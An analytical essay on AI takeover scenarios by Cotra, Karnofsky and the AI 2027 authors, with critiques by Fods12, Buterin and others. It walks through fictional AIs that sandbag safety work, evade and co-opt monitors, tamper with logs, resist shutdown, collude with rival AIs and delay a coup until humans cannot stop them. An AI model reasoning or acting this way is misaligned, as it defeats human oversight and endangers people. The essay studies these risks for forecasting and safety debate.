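Suppose some copies of Alex try to seize control too early and Magma stops them. Under the naive safety assumption, Magma gives the attempt a very low score, searches its records for similar behaviour and trains Alex not to repeat it. The misbehaviour that Magma can detect becomes much rarer.

As in Christiano's example of the wrecked server, Alex might learn to avoid only the attempts that humans can still punish. A coup that succeeds quickly would stop Magma from entering the low score, so punishing failed attempts doesn't make such a coup less attractive. Cotra thought Magma's response would probably select for patience.

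Magma would struggle to tell whether Alex had given up on seizing control or was only waiting. It could stage a fake opportunity to take over, but Alex might suspect a test and wait for evidence that would be too hard to fake, such as someone factoring an extremely large number, an example Christiano suggested to Cotra. Years of good behaviour would then reassure only people who were already optimistic. Magma could shut Alex down instead, but Cotra expected that to put it at a serious disadvantage, since another company might soon deploy something similar.

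### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Cotra assumed that enough copies of Alex could defeat humanity if they wanted to. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky defended that assumption in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes. He supposed that AI systems were working together to overthrow humans, without addressing why they would. Bostrom's AI wins because it is much more intelligent than people, but Karnofsky argued that AI systems of roughly human ability could also win if there were enough of them.

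To estimate how many there might be, he used figures from an earlier report by Cotra on the computing power that human-level AI would need. He assumed that it would take 10³⁰ calculations to train the first such system, and 10¹⁴ calculations per second to run one copy. Dividing the first number by the second gives the total running time that the same computing power could buy:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

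If training had taken a year, the same chips could run about 300 million copies for the next year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then find ways to run more copies on each chip and earn money to rent more chips.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much more computing power it takes to train a system than to run it. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, there would be three million copies, which is the workforce of a large company rather than a large country. Karnofsky chose figures that fit human-level AI arriving early, around 2036, and noted that the report's central assumptions would give an even higher total.

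People could try to switch off the servers, however many copies there are. Karnofsky thought the AI systems would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and build equipment. They might persuade or threaten people into renting it for them. They might also send a company false reports while using its servers for their own purposes, or defend some territory with military drones they were already operating.

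The last of these is easiest if humans have delegated a great deal. Karnofsky expected them to, because AI systems would be profitable, and he expected the systems to behave well while they waited for an opportunity. But he didn't think widespread delegation was necessary. If people ran very few AI systems, the first one to escape could hack some servers, copy itself, make money and recruit people to rent more servers. Karnofsky considered this situation "in many ways even more dangerous", partly because the escaped AI would have little competition for most of the world's computers.

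Delegation could therefore make a takeover easier or harder. It gives AI systems servers, robots and perhaps weapons, but it also adds many other AI systems that might catch a rogue one. The outcome depends on whether those other systems side with humans or with the rogue system. Karnofsky thought a balance of power among companies and governments would help little if their AI systems were willing to coordinate against all of them.

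### Can more intelligence build things faster?

*A critique of AI takeover scenarios* (2022), by the Effective Altruism Forum user Fods12, raised practical objections to Cotra's and Karnofsky's essays and to one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that orders proteins from an online laboratory and tricks someone into mixing them. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which makes tiny machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at once.

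Fods12 thought all three writers overestimated how much intelligence alone can achieve. The number of scientific papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, with no obvious acceleration in progress. Physical projects are also slow. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. An AI designing a lethal bacterium would have to test it on living things. Fods12 also doubted that an AI could win followers as Napoleon did, through personal presence and accomplishments, and pointed out that governments could freeze its money.

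These objections are strongest against Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the AI has to invent and build its weapon quickly and in secret. In Cotra's story, they mostly affect the speed of growth. If chip factories and experiments limit that speed, a million extra researchers may not produce another million soon, and Magma's staff would have more time to understand what the copies were doing.

Commenters on the post replied that AI would also speed up gathering evidence and building tools. One compared a superintelligent AI to video game speedrunners, who finish much faster than good ordinary players because they know exactly what to do. An AI that skilled might need far fewer experiments, and only one of many possible technologies would have to work. The commenter guessed that getting from human-level AI to swarms of tiny robots would take between a day and five years, and suspected that Fods12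 would say about three to ten years.

I think the better reply comes from delegation itself.

The objections mostly apply to an AI that has to build things in secret or against human opposition, but Alex builds things because Magma asked it to. People would supply its materials, run its experiments and pay for its factories. A ten-year construction time would do little to protect people who wanted the project finished. Alex also wouldn't need Napoleon's charisma to get their help, as long as it remained useful.

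Fods12's examples still count against a very fast takeover. If construction took ten years and happened in the open, people would have that long to find out what Alex wants, and possibly to change their minds. Cotra's story would then look more like Christiano's, with a long handover before the seizure.

### Cotra's position in October 2025

Cotra's claims about training date from 2022, when she could point to GPT-3 as a model with little situational awareness. When Rob Wiblin interviewed her again on 20 October 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that situational awareness had since become a mainstream topic and that research had partly confirmed her concern that models punished for bad behaviour may learn to hide it. Both developments make the training game more plausible, but they provide much less evidence about whether an AI would go on to seize power.

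In the interview, Cotra said that by the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at every task they can do remotely from a computer. She expected weaker AI systems to have changed the world considerably by then, unlike in the Magma story. The expert-level systems could use human labour to build robots, and perhaps within a year or two they could run the whole process of making more chips and robots.

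She also thought uncontrollable superintelligence might arrive only about 12 months after AI research was automated, unless people deliberately slowed things down. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, counts this research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%.

Much of the interview was about delegating safety work to AI, which hardly features in the Magma story. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI systems to help make later ones safe. Cotra was fairly optimistic about this idea, and also wanted to use AI to improve defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. But a misaligned AI would have reason to do this work badly. It might neglect pandemic defences, for example, if it wanted to be able to threaten people with a bioweapon later. Checking everything would slow the work down, but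 if humans don't check, Cotra said, "we hand the AIs the power to take over".

Cotra was reasonably confident that people could get useful work out of early systems without fully trusting them. She thought the most likely reason for the plan to fail was that companies would put too little effort into it. A company with the AI equivalent of 100,000 very capable people might assign only 100 of them to safety, for fear of falling behind competitors. In 2022 she had assumed racing and a weak safety effort to keep her argument simple, but by 2025 something similar was her leading explanation of how the companies' actual plans could go wrong.

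Cotra wanted companies to publish how many of their code changes were both written and reviewed mostly by AI, as a sign of how much authority they had handed over. Outsiders might not know otherwise, since a company could keep its strongest systems for internal use, as one does in the scenario *AI 2027*. If clear signs appeared that an intelligence explosion was starting, she would want to spread the transition over ten or twenty years instead of one.

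Cotra has since joined METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, and has considered when AI could do without people altogether. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she wrote that this was plausibly five to ten years away. The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, and thought it might never happen. If Lee is right, Alex could still seize control of Magma, or even of a government, but it would have to keep people alive and working to maintain its power plants and chip factories.

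## The race ending of AI 2027: research, government and armies are handed over before humans are killed

In Cotra's story, the AI takes over after one company hands over its research and parts of its business. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) begins with a similar company, but people go on to give the AI power in the government, then in the armed forces and a new robot economy. They agree to each step before the AI kills them.

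Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's material as a story. Eli Lifland, another author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wrote the scenario because they knew of no good one that tried to play events all the way through.

Christiano and Cotra told stories to make an argument, whereas Kokotajlo and his co-authors offer AI 2027 as a forecast, or at least as their best guess at one path among many. They wrote one period, asked what would most plausibly come next, and continued until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. The resulting scenario, which they call the race ending, finishes with human extinction. They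 later added a more hopeful ending that branches off in October 2027.

### Research goes first

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain decides early to build AI that speeds up AI research, because that seems the quickest way to stay ahead. In early 2026, its AI Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and China steals it a month later. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which writes code better than any human. By June, most of the company's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful.

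Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. Each copy is better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 of them at about 50 times human speed. Together they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Managers give Agent-4 the work because nobody else can do it as fast, without ever deciding to put it in charge. Eventually the staff know only about as much of what goes on as a board of directors would. Agent-4 also runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, because it is the best hacker available and China has already stolen one model.

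Agent-4 is misaligned for reasons similar to those Cotra gives. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and the trainers can check its honesty in only a few fields. It develops the goals of continuing its research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding being shut down. It gives human preferences about as much weight as most people give those of insects.

Agent-4 does not try to escape from its data centre. Kokotajlo and colleagues think an escape is possible but unlikely, because humans would probably notice eventually and Agent-4 would lose what it gains by staying. If it keeps looking trustworthy, OpenBrain will give it more responsibility and let it design the next model. AI 2027 also lists reasons this prediction might be wrong. For example, Agent-4 might find it hard to give a successor the goals it wants, and copies outside the data centre could act without waiting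 for human approval.

### A committee votes 6–4

OpenBrain's researchers find evidence, though not proof, that Agent-4 is working against them. Copies of it get better at some safety research when testers add random noise to the model, which suggests that it had been doing the work badly on purpose. Other tests suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. In October someone leaks a memo about these findings to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

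The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. A pause would give away the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The short summary of *AI 2027* adds another motive: the people deciding would lose a lot of power if research slowed down. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 with some extra training and monitoring. The warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 is still misaligned.

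In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in several dozen outside experts and questions the copies separately. The copies' answers contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. It then builds less capable systems that reason in English, so that people can read their thoughts. Humanity survives, although a small committee ends up with enormous power.

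Only two of the ten members would have to change sides for the story to reach its other ending. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said the team had looked for the smallest change to the story that might plausibly lead to an acceptable outcome. He called that path "incredibly terrifying" and did not recommend it, because people would have to be quite lucky for it to work.

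The vote is close because the evidence is ambiguous, and that ambiguity depends partly on a technical assumption. In March 2027, OpenBrain lets its models reason in long strings of numbers instead of written English, which makes them more capable but makes their reasoning much harder to read. *AI 2027* acknowledges that companies might not do this. It says that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be considerably more optimistic.

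### Agent-5 enters the government

After the vote, Agent-4's main job is to design its successor, Agent-5. OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the company's written principles, but Agent-4 builds it around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. About ten people on the project specialise in AI alignment. They also have many copies of Agent-3, but cannot rely on its judgement. When people ask Agent-4 to explain its research, it claims the work is too complicated for them.

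OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027, with 400,000 copies working closely together. The company keeps its monitoring system, but Agent-5 evades it. Three older models do the monitoring, but two are obsolete and the third, Agent-4, is on Agent-5's side.

Agent-5 now asks for more autonomy, offering to improve power plants and data centres, invent profitable products, lobby the government for OpenBrain and help the military win the arms race. The committee gladly agrees because it decided a month ago that Agent-4 was probably safe, nothing bad has happened since, and China is still close behind. Meanwhile China's leader, whose own researchers have told him the AIs may be misaligned, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the country should stop while it is winning, and the race continues.

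In December, senior members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders get access to Agent-5. Almost all of them talk to it for hours every day, and those who refuse fall behind rivals who use it. Within a few months, most senior officials trust it as an adviser. By then, they rely on it for their work and would miss it as they would a best friend.

Kokotajlo and colleagues think this part of the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many important people already believe that it is trustworthy and its advice really is better than anyone else's. They do not assume that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything.

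### The coup that Agent-5 decides against

In the same month, Agent-5 considers seizing power openly. There is enough disruption that Agent-5 could plausibly create a pretext for a coup, but it decides not to because humans could probably still "pull the plug". It prefers to gain power through existing institutions, and it breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out.

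Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that Agent-5 is so cautious because humans are still physically stronger and have nuclear weapons, so a failed coup could stop it permanently or set it back a long way. It also has little to lose by waiting. If it wants to settle space, a delay of a few years would shrink the region it could eventually reach by only a tiny fraction.

Some invented numbers show how strong this reasoning is. Suppose that a coup in December 2027 would succeed with a probability of 90%, that one in 2030 would succeed with a probability of 99%, and that failure is worth nothing. If waiting reduces the value of winning by a fraction *d*, Agent-5 should wait as long as

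0.99 × (1 − *d*) > 0.90

which is true whenever *d* is below about 9%. The authors think the real cost of delay is far smaller than that. The 99% has to allow for the risk that humans discover the plan in the meantime, but Agent-5 can keep this risk low because it evades the monitors and advises the people who would have to act on a warning.

AI 2027 describes December 2027 as "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. The killing comes about two and a half years later. Agent-5 therefore passes the point of no return without attacking anyone, while generals still command human soldiers and almost none of the robots exist.

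At the beginning of 2028, people could still physically switch off the data centres, but hardly anyone in a position to give the order would want to. The summary of *AI 2027* describes a government so dependent on the influence of the AI, Agent-5, that it is very unlikely to shut the system down. But the US presidential election in November 2028 might bring in people who had never relied on Agent-5, and a defector or a scandal could also change minds. In the story, Agent-5 handles politics well enough to prevent this, but for about a year its safety depends on persuasion rather than force.

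### What the robot economy adds

At the end of 2027, Agent-5 has a lot of influence but still needs people to keep the power stations and chip factories running. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expects companies to automate AI research before most other work, so the outside world will not have changed much by the time superintelligence arrives. From then on, AIs will need robots for almost any of their goals. People will want robots too, for making money, repairing roads and competing with China.

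In *AI 2027*, the American military hands control to AI because of the Chinese threat. During 2028, Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using DeepCent's AI to build terrifying weapons, including some that would help with a nuclear first strike. It promises weapons that can counter them within months. The commanders reluctantly take humans out of the loop. Chinese AIs are giving their own commanders the same warnings about the United States. DeepCent's leading model has already worked out what Agent-5 is doing, and the two AIs have agreed to support each other against humans.

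By this time each army has good reason to fear the other, so an American general who suspected Agent-5 of exaggerating might still vote to use it. Refusing would be safe only if the Chinese generals also refused.

Both governments set up special economic zones to build the weapons faster. AI does the planning in these zones, and most regulations do not apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs move to the zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 instructs them step by step through phones and smart glasses. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories. By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million robots a month.

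AI 2027 estimates that the economy in these zones would double in about a year without outside trade, and faster while it could trade with the human economy. The ordinary world economy doubles roughly every twenty years. AI 2027 bases the early part of its estimate on the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making aircraft and tanks, and guesses that superintelligent managers could make such a switch about five times faster.

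Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he chose the factor of five because the best industrialists seem to build things much faster than other very capable ones, so humans are probably not close to any limit. If Elon Musk can build twice as fast as his strongest rivals, he argued, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. This is a reason to expect some improvement over wartime speeds, but it doesn't justify any particular number, and Kokotajlo called the figure a guess.

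For the speed at which factories could reproduce themselves, Kokotajlo and colleagues did a rough calculation about Tesla's factory in Shanghai. It has 4.5 million square feet of floor, and the Empire State Building has 2.77 million and weighs 365,000 tons. If the two weighed the same per square foot, the factory would weigh

365,000 × 4.5 ÷ 2.77 ≈ 590,000 tons

The factory makes about 750,000 cars a year at two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it would produce its own weight in less than five months. Plants can double in weeks and algae in hours. AI 2027 cites this as evidence that physics would allow a robot economy to grow much faster still.

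The weight of the cars is an incomplete measure of production. Tesla buys steel, batteries and chips from other companies, and a self-sufficient robot economy would have to reproduce their mines and factories too. A ton of car is also much easier to make than a ton of chip-making equipment. AI 2027 accepts that the zones would depend on human suppliers at first, and expects AIs to find new mines and methods before those suppliers become too small to meet the zones' needs.

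The final scenes also depend on growth continuing to speed up. If production doubled only once a year, a million robots a month at the end of 2028 would become about 2.8 million a month by mid-2030, and the zones would have built a little over 30 million robots in that time. That would be a formidable army, but probably too few to fill large parts of the ocean and cover the prairies with factories, as happens in the story.

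Rodriguez suggested to Kokotajlo that regulations, lobbyists and slow adoption of new technology would hold the robots back. Kokotajlo agreed that they would slow the build-up enormously, and said this was why it took a whole year. He added that countries at war had overcome the same obstacles. He had also looked into claims that some mineral would run short, and found none that came close to changing the outcome.

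The wartime record is good evidence that a country under threat can mass-produce a machine it already knows how to make. Kokotajlo's more recent example was Ukraine, which went from making perhaps a few hundred drones a year to several million. Neither case involved an industry that could run without people. Timothy B. Lee doubts that AI will ever run one, so his objection applies more to the second half of the build-up than to the first.

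If the build-up works, it removes both obstacles Agent-5 faced in December 2027. Humans can no longer win a fight against the AIs, and the AIs no longer need humans to keep their computers running.

### One successor for both countries, then the killing

By 2029 the United States and China both have huge stocks of new weapons. Their AIs propose that the two countries replace their existing AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, whose goal is supposed to be the flourishing of both countries and everyone else. The two governments accept because they want to end the arms race, and inspectors watch as the new system replaces the old ones.

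*AI 2027* explains in an appendix why such an arrangement could appeal to governments that do not trust each other. Once most of a country's computers run the new AI, its own infrastructure will help find any hidden data centre that breaks the agreement. The same mechanism suits two misaligned AIs that would rather not fight a war. Consensus-1 serves the goals of the systems that designed it, and humans have lost the only rival AI powerful enough to expose Agent-5.

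Everyone now knows that the AIs could overpower them. Leaders only appear to be in charge, and most people live comfortably on a generous basic income. Consensus-1 still waits because it cares above all about winning reliably, and the longer it goes without betraying anyone, the stronger and more trusted it becomes.

By early 2030 the robot economy has run out of space in its zones, and Consensus-1 easily gets permission to build in areas where people live. It expands around them for about three months. In mid-2030 it decides they are too much of an obstacle. It kills almost everyone with a biological weapon, and its robots kill the survivors.

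By this time Consensus-1 has little to gain from waiting, because its chance of success can hardly get any higher. Humans are now also in its way, since they occupy land that it wants. It does not act out of fear that they will switch it off. AI 2027 gives the motive only one sentence, which is not much for the most important act in the story, especially as people had been agreeing to everything Consensus-1 asked for.

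### How sure the authors are

*AI 2027* states that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, because for those years it could extend existing trends in computing power and test scores. It says progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. From October 2027 onwards, it guesses the strategy of systems more capable than its writers, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The writers explored many other branches and invited readers to write their own.

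The date in the title caused trouble, and on 22 November 2025 the authors added a note that they did not know exactly when artificial general intelligence would arrive. When they published the story, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Someone can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably happen after 2028. The story has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, while Lifland's median for that was 2030.

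Kokotajlo later regretted not following a suggestion to call the scenario "AI 2028". Journalists then misreported how the forecasts had changed, and the AI Futures Project tried to correct them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. A delay of a few years would leave the order of events the same but would give people more time to notice what they were handing over.

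### Would leaders hand over this much?

A reviewer of *AI 2027* for Inference Magazine agreed that AI would soon write code extremely well, but doubted that this would speed up research as much as *AI 2027* predicts. Researchers at AI companies already have more ideas than they can test. One source told the reviewer that a company may have to test a new design in experiments of 10 or 12 different sizes before using it in a major training run, and some of these experiments take weeks. The reviewer guessed that superhuman coders would speed up research by a factor of between 1.2 and 3, compared with about 5 under the method in *AI 2027*.

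AI 2027 allows for some of this. In the story, 300,000 superhuman researchers working at 50 times human speed make progress only 50 times faster, because they have to wait for experiments. But the size of the effect matters for the first stage, because if each generation of AI took a year to build instead of a few months, OpenBrain's safety researchers would have much longer to collect evidence before the committee voted.

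The same reviewer found the politicians' behaviour "extremely unrealistic". Great powers fear anything that might upset nuclear deterrence, so the prospect of a decisive victory over China would alarm American officials rather than delight them. Both countries would want to check the other's capabilities. Other governments would also do more than hold summits and complain.

The war games that Kokotajlo's team ran partly support this. He told 80,000 Hours that in probably most of them, the players acting as American and Chinese leaders strongly wanted some kind of deal. In the race ending, China asks for one when a deal could still make a difference, but the United States refuses, and the AIs are writing the terms by the time both countries agree.

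The reviewer thought the scenario less frightening because it depended on irresponsible leaders, but admitted that it was hard to say what a responsible leader should do. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic whom the reviewer quoted, complained that AI 2027 made a terrible outcome look unavoidable and hid the points at which people could act. The complaint seems unfair to the first half of the story, in which the committee nearly votes the other way and the President turns down a treaty. It fits the second half better, since no human decision makes any difference after December 2027.

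Kokotajlo does not think the race ending requires unusually reckless people. In the same interview, he said that most staff at AI companies were in effect aiming for it, because they expected to sort out alignment as they went along.

### Why does only the attacker improve?

Most early critics of the scenario disputed its dates, but in July 2025 Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questioned its ending in *My response to AI 2027*. He pointed out that the leading AI acquires almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes, even though medicine in the same story has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to equip buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors.

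Buterin estimated that such defences might cut the transmission of airborne disease 18-fold: a factor of four from cleaner air, three from telling people at once that they are infected, and 1.5 from modest improvements to the immune system. A patient who would otherwise infect 15 people would then infect fewer than one on average, so the outbreak would die out.

Buterin accepted that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But people could deter an attack without being able to win such a war, because an already powerful AI would have a strong reason not to attack if it would probably fail even in part. Agent-5 reasons this way in December 2027, when it gives up the idea of a coup because humans might stop it. Good defences could keep an AI deterred for years.

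These defences would work only if three conditions all held. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security without being controlled by the leading AI. That AI must be unable to hack all of their systems at once. It must not control information so completely that nobody sees any need for defence. Buterin thought the first condition depended on choices that governments had yet to make, and that pessimists were too quick to give up on the other two. He thought developers could use very capable AI to remove security flaws before releasing their software, though he knew that many security experts were less hopeful. He also thought people could have a loyal personal AI to check what a more persuasive AI told them.

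In the race ending, people have delegated running the armies, handling cybersecurity and advising politicians to Agent-5 and its successor. Buterin's disagreement with AI 2027 is therefore less about medicine than about who will operate the defences in 2030.

Kokotajlo (2025) made this his main reply in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. In the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there is no trustworthy second-strongest AI to install the filters. He imagined that the leading companies would absorb or crush their competitors during 2028. New medicines would then come from the same AIs that were planning the takeover, and those AIs could neglect any invention that might get in their way. Even if a country like France survived the first attack, it would still have to defeat a robot army built by the world's two largest economies.

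Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be messier than the story, perhaps more like a war than a single clean strike, and said AI 2027 had kept it simple partly to save words. He agreed that people would have more time to build defences if AI took longer to arrive, and he shared Buterin's worry about relying on one dominant AI. He challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario running to 2035, and predicted that the plot would get stuck on who could build the loyal AIs before Agent-5 began to undermine them.

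Commenters on Kokotajlo's post asked whether humans would notice if their AIs kept failing to invent useful defences. Tom Davidson suggested that human experts could list the 50 most promising ideas and compare their list with the AI's. If the AI had missed an excellent one, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo answered that if outside experts made a similar list of reforms for OpenAI today, the company would not be carrying out most of their top choices, and people would disagree about what that proved.

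Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought the comparison depended on who applied the pressure. A few campaigners cannot make OpenAI change, but the US government and most of the public together probably could. If everyone at OpenBrain wanted better defences, their demands might have a real effect on the AIs. Kokotajlo agreed, but he had imagined leaders who trusted Agent-5 and a few junior employees who did not. That matches the situation after the 6–4 vote, when the people who suspect the AI can no longer restrict it.

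Davidson also questioned the pact between the American and Chinese AIs. A misaligned AI could betray the others to humans for a reward, and humans might make more believable promises than other AIs, because they have courts and laws that they want to preserve. Finnveden favoured offering such deals. But he doubted that humans would promise an AI a large share of future resources, even to prevent a takeover, and he expected very capable AIs to eventually become too good at deceiving people about who was on whose side. Nobody makes DeepCent's AI an offer in the race ending, but a 2026 variant ends in a bargain.

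## A 2026 variant in which partial delegation ends in a bargain

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), misaligned AIs offer a deal and the other side accepts it. The story starts in the world of AI 2027 and changes two things. OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are only a month behind it. Agent-4 also resists when people try to shut it down, which it does not do in AI 2027's more hopeful ending.

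The author, who signs as Steven, also made alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and the AIs more persuasive. Steven kept the dates the same to simplify the comparison, and expects similar dynamics if superhuman AI arrives in 2030 or 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose between possible plots. Kokotajlo admitted that Agent-4's surrender was a flaw in AI 2027, because such a system would probably find some way to fight.

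### From one company to a dozen governments

Competition for customers and investors pushes the three American companies to sell their best models early. A hospital network has NeuroMorph's model update the software that dispenses its medicines. To make the software faster, the model removes a safety check that is rarely needed, and four intensive-care patients die. Its logs show that it knew about the risk of overdoses and did not tell the engineers. NeuroMorph then raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9%. Elaris uses some of the resulting research to build Elara-3, which is aligned.

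OpenBrain spends only 3% on safety and ends up with Agent-4, which is misaligned. Agent-4 expects its developers to find this out, so it plans an escape. It does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it can both let Chinese hackers steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hide the theft. If it instead copied itself to a server, it would have little computing power and no allies.

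The stolen copy goes to DeepCent, where people already let their own AI, Deep-1, handle security, write the training code and decide which experiments to run. The staff give Deep-1 Agent-4 to study. Deep-1 is also misaligned. It evades DeepCent's monitoring, talks to Agent-4 and agrees to work with it.

One reader asked why Agent-4, the more intelligent of the two, would not take over the partnership. Steven answered on the AI Futures Project blog that DeepCent's staff trust Deep-1 more than an American model, so Deep-1 could probably persuade them to shut Agent-4 down. Deep-1 is also fairly desperate, because the United States has far more computing power and Deep-1 will almost certainly lose to the leading American AI without help.

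Meanwhile someone leaks the evidence against Agent-4, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its records, but the President decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and has OpenBrain shut it down. DeepCent freezes its copies as a precaution. By then Deep-1, renamed Deep-2, is nearly as capable as Agent-4, and Agent-4 has smuggled its weights onto cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud services around the world.

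In November 2027, Agent-4 publishes its weights and writes to political leaders in several dozen countries. It claims that the Americans got rid of it because it refused to help them dominate everyone else. It concedes that the leaders have reason not to trust it completely, and promises that they can watch what it does and shut it down at any time. The United States threatens sanctions against any country that runs Agent-4. It also offers to divide 15% of its AI computing power among governments that let American inspectors check their data centres, and to give them access to Elara-3. Over a dozen countries refuse, including Russia, India, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan, and cautiously start giving Agent-4 low-stakes tasks.

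Agent-4 then creates a need for its own services. It secretly helps hackers, terrorists and other criminals, while governments that use it for policing and cyberdefence see crime fall sharply. As leaders come to expect a war, many put it in charge of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles.

Governments grant that military access knowingly. Where they withhold access, Agent-4 breaks into their military software and plants backdoors. It also works with a few terrorist groups to start making viruses. Deep-2 controls a substantial part of China's military technology, though the story leaves open how much of this China's leaders agreed to. Neither AI manages to get into any country's nuclear command systems.

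### A 10% chance of winning

Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, and much of that depends on turning humans against one another. Waiting would hurt them because the United States is using its much larger supply of chips to improve Elara-3, which will soon be far ahead of both misaligned AIs, so they decide to force a crisis now. In AI 2027's race ending, by contrast, the AI gains by waiting because people keep giving it more power.

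On 4 December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that they might respond with nuclear weapons if the United States keeps advancing its AI. American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 advises against it because the AIs behind them don't fear retaliation as human leaders do. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and stops there. A world war now looks unlikely, so the two AIs contact Elara-3 and propose a settlement.

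Deep-2 and Agent-4 don't care much about Earth and will leave it to Elara-3, but they want most of the rest of the universe. After some negotiation, Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Deep-2's share is twice Agent-4's because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

The misaligned AIs have good reason to want this. Suppose the winner of a war gets all of space and the loser gets nothing. With a 10% chance of winning, they would get 10% of space on average by fighting, compared with 75% from the deal.

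Elara-3's choice is harder to explain, because on the same assumptions its side could expect 90% by fighting. If *V* is the value it places on a share of space and *C* is the expected harm from the war itself, it should accept the deal only if

*V*(25%) > 0.9 × *V*(100%) − *C*

This can hold if a quarter of the universe is nearly as good as all of it, or if the war would be terrible even for the winner. Steven relies on both. Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths, and like the people it represents, it would rather have a smaller share than risk losing everything. The other two AIs know this and ask for more than their strength would justify.

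They still do remarkably well. *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War* summarises a 1995 argument by the political scientist James Fearon that rational rivals should divide what they want roughly in proportion to their military strength, since war would destroy some of it. In the hopeful ending of AI 2027, an American AI secretly makes a similar deal with DeepCent's AI, and the American side gets most of space because it is stronger. An American negotiator in the 2026 story could reasonably have held out for better terms.

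The AIs have something to bargain over because people have delegated some power to Agent-4 and Deep-2, but not too much. If those two had lacked the drones, missiles and viruses, Elara-3 could have ignored them until it was strong enough to deal with them. If governments had also handed over a robot economy, the chance of a successful takeover would have been much higher than 10%. The bargain also depends on Elara-3, because without a trustworthy AI about to overtake them, Agent-4 and Deep-2 could have kept collecting power.

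### What competition changes

Steven thinks a close race between companies has three main effects. Each company is more reluctant to slow down for safety. Companies also release powerful models sooner, so the public and the government find out earlier what AI can do. Finally, powerful models are more varied, which makes it more likely that at least one is aligned, but also that at least one is not.

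The story gives the first effect little weight, because OpenBrain spends so little on safety in AI 2027 that competition can hardly make it spend less. That is fair for OpenBrain, but competition could weaken safety more at Elaris. Elaris falls behind because its models reason in text that people can read, and it eventually switches to reasoning that people can't read. NeuroMorph's research lets it switch safely. If the research had come a few months later, the United States might have had no aligned AI to negotiate for it.

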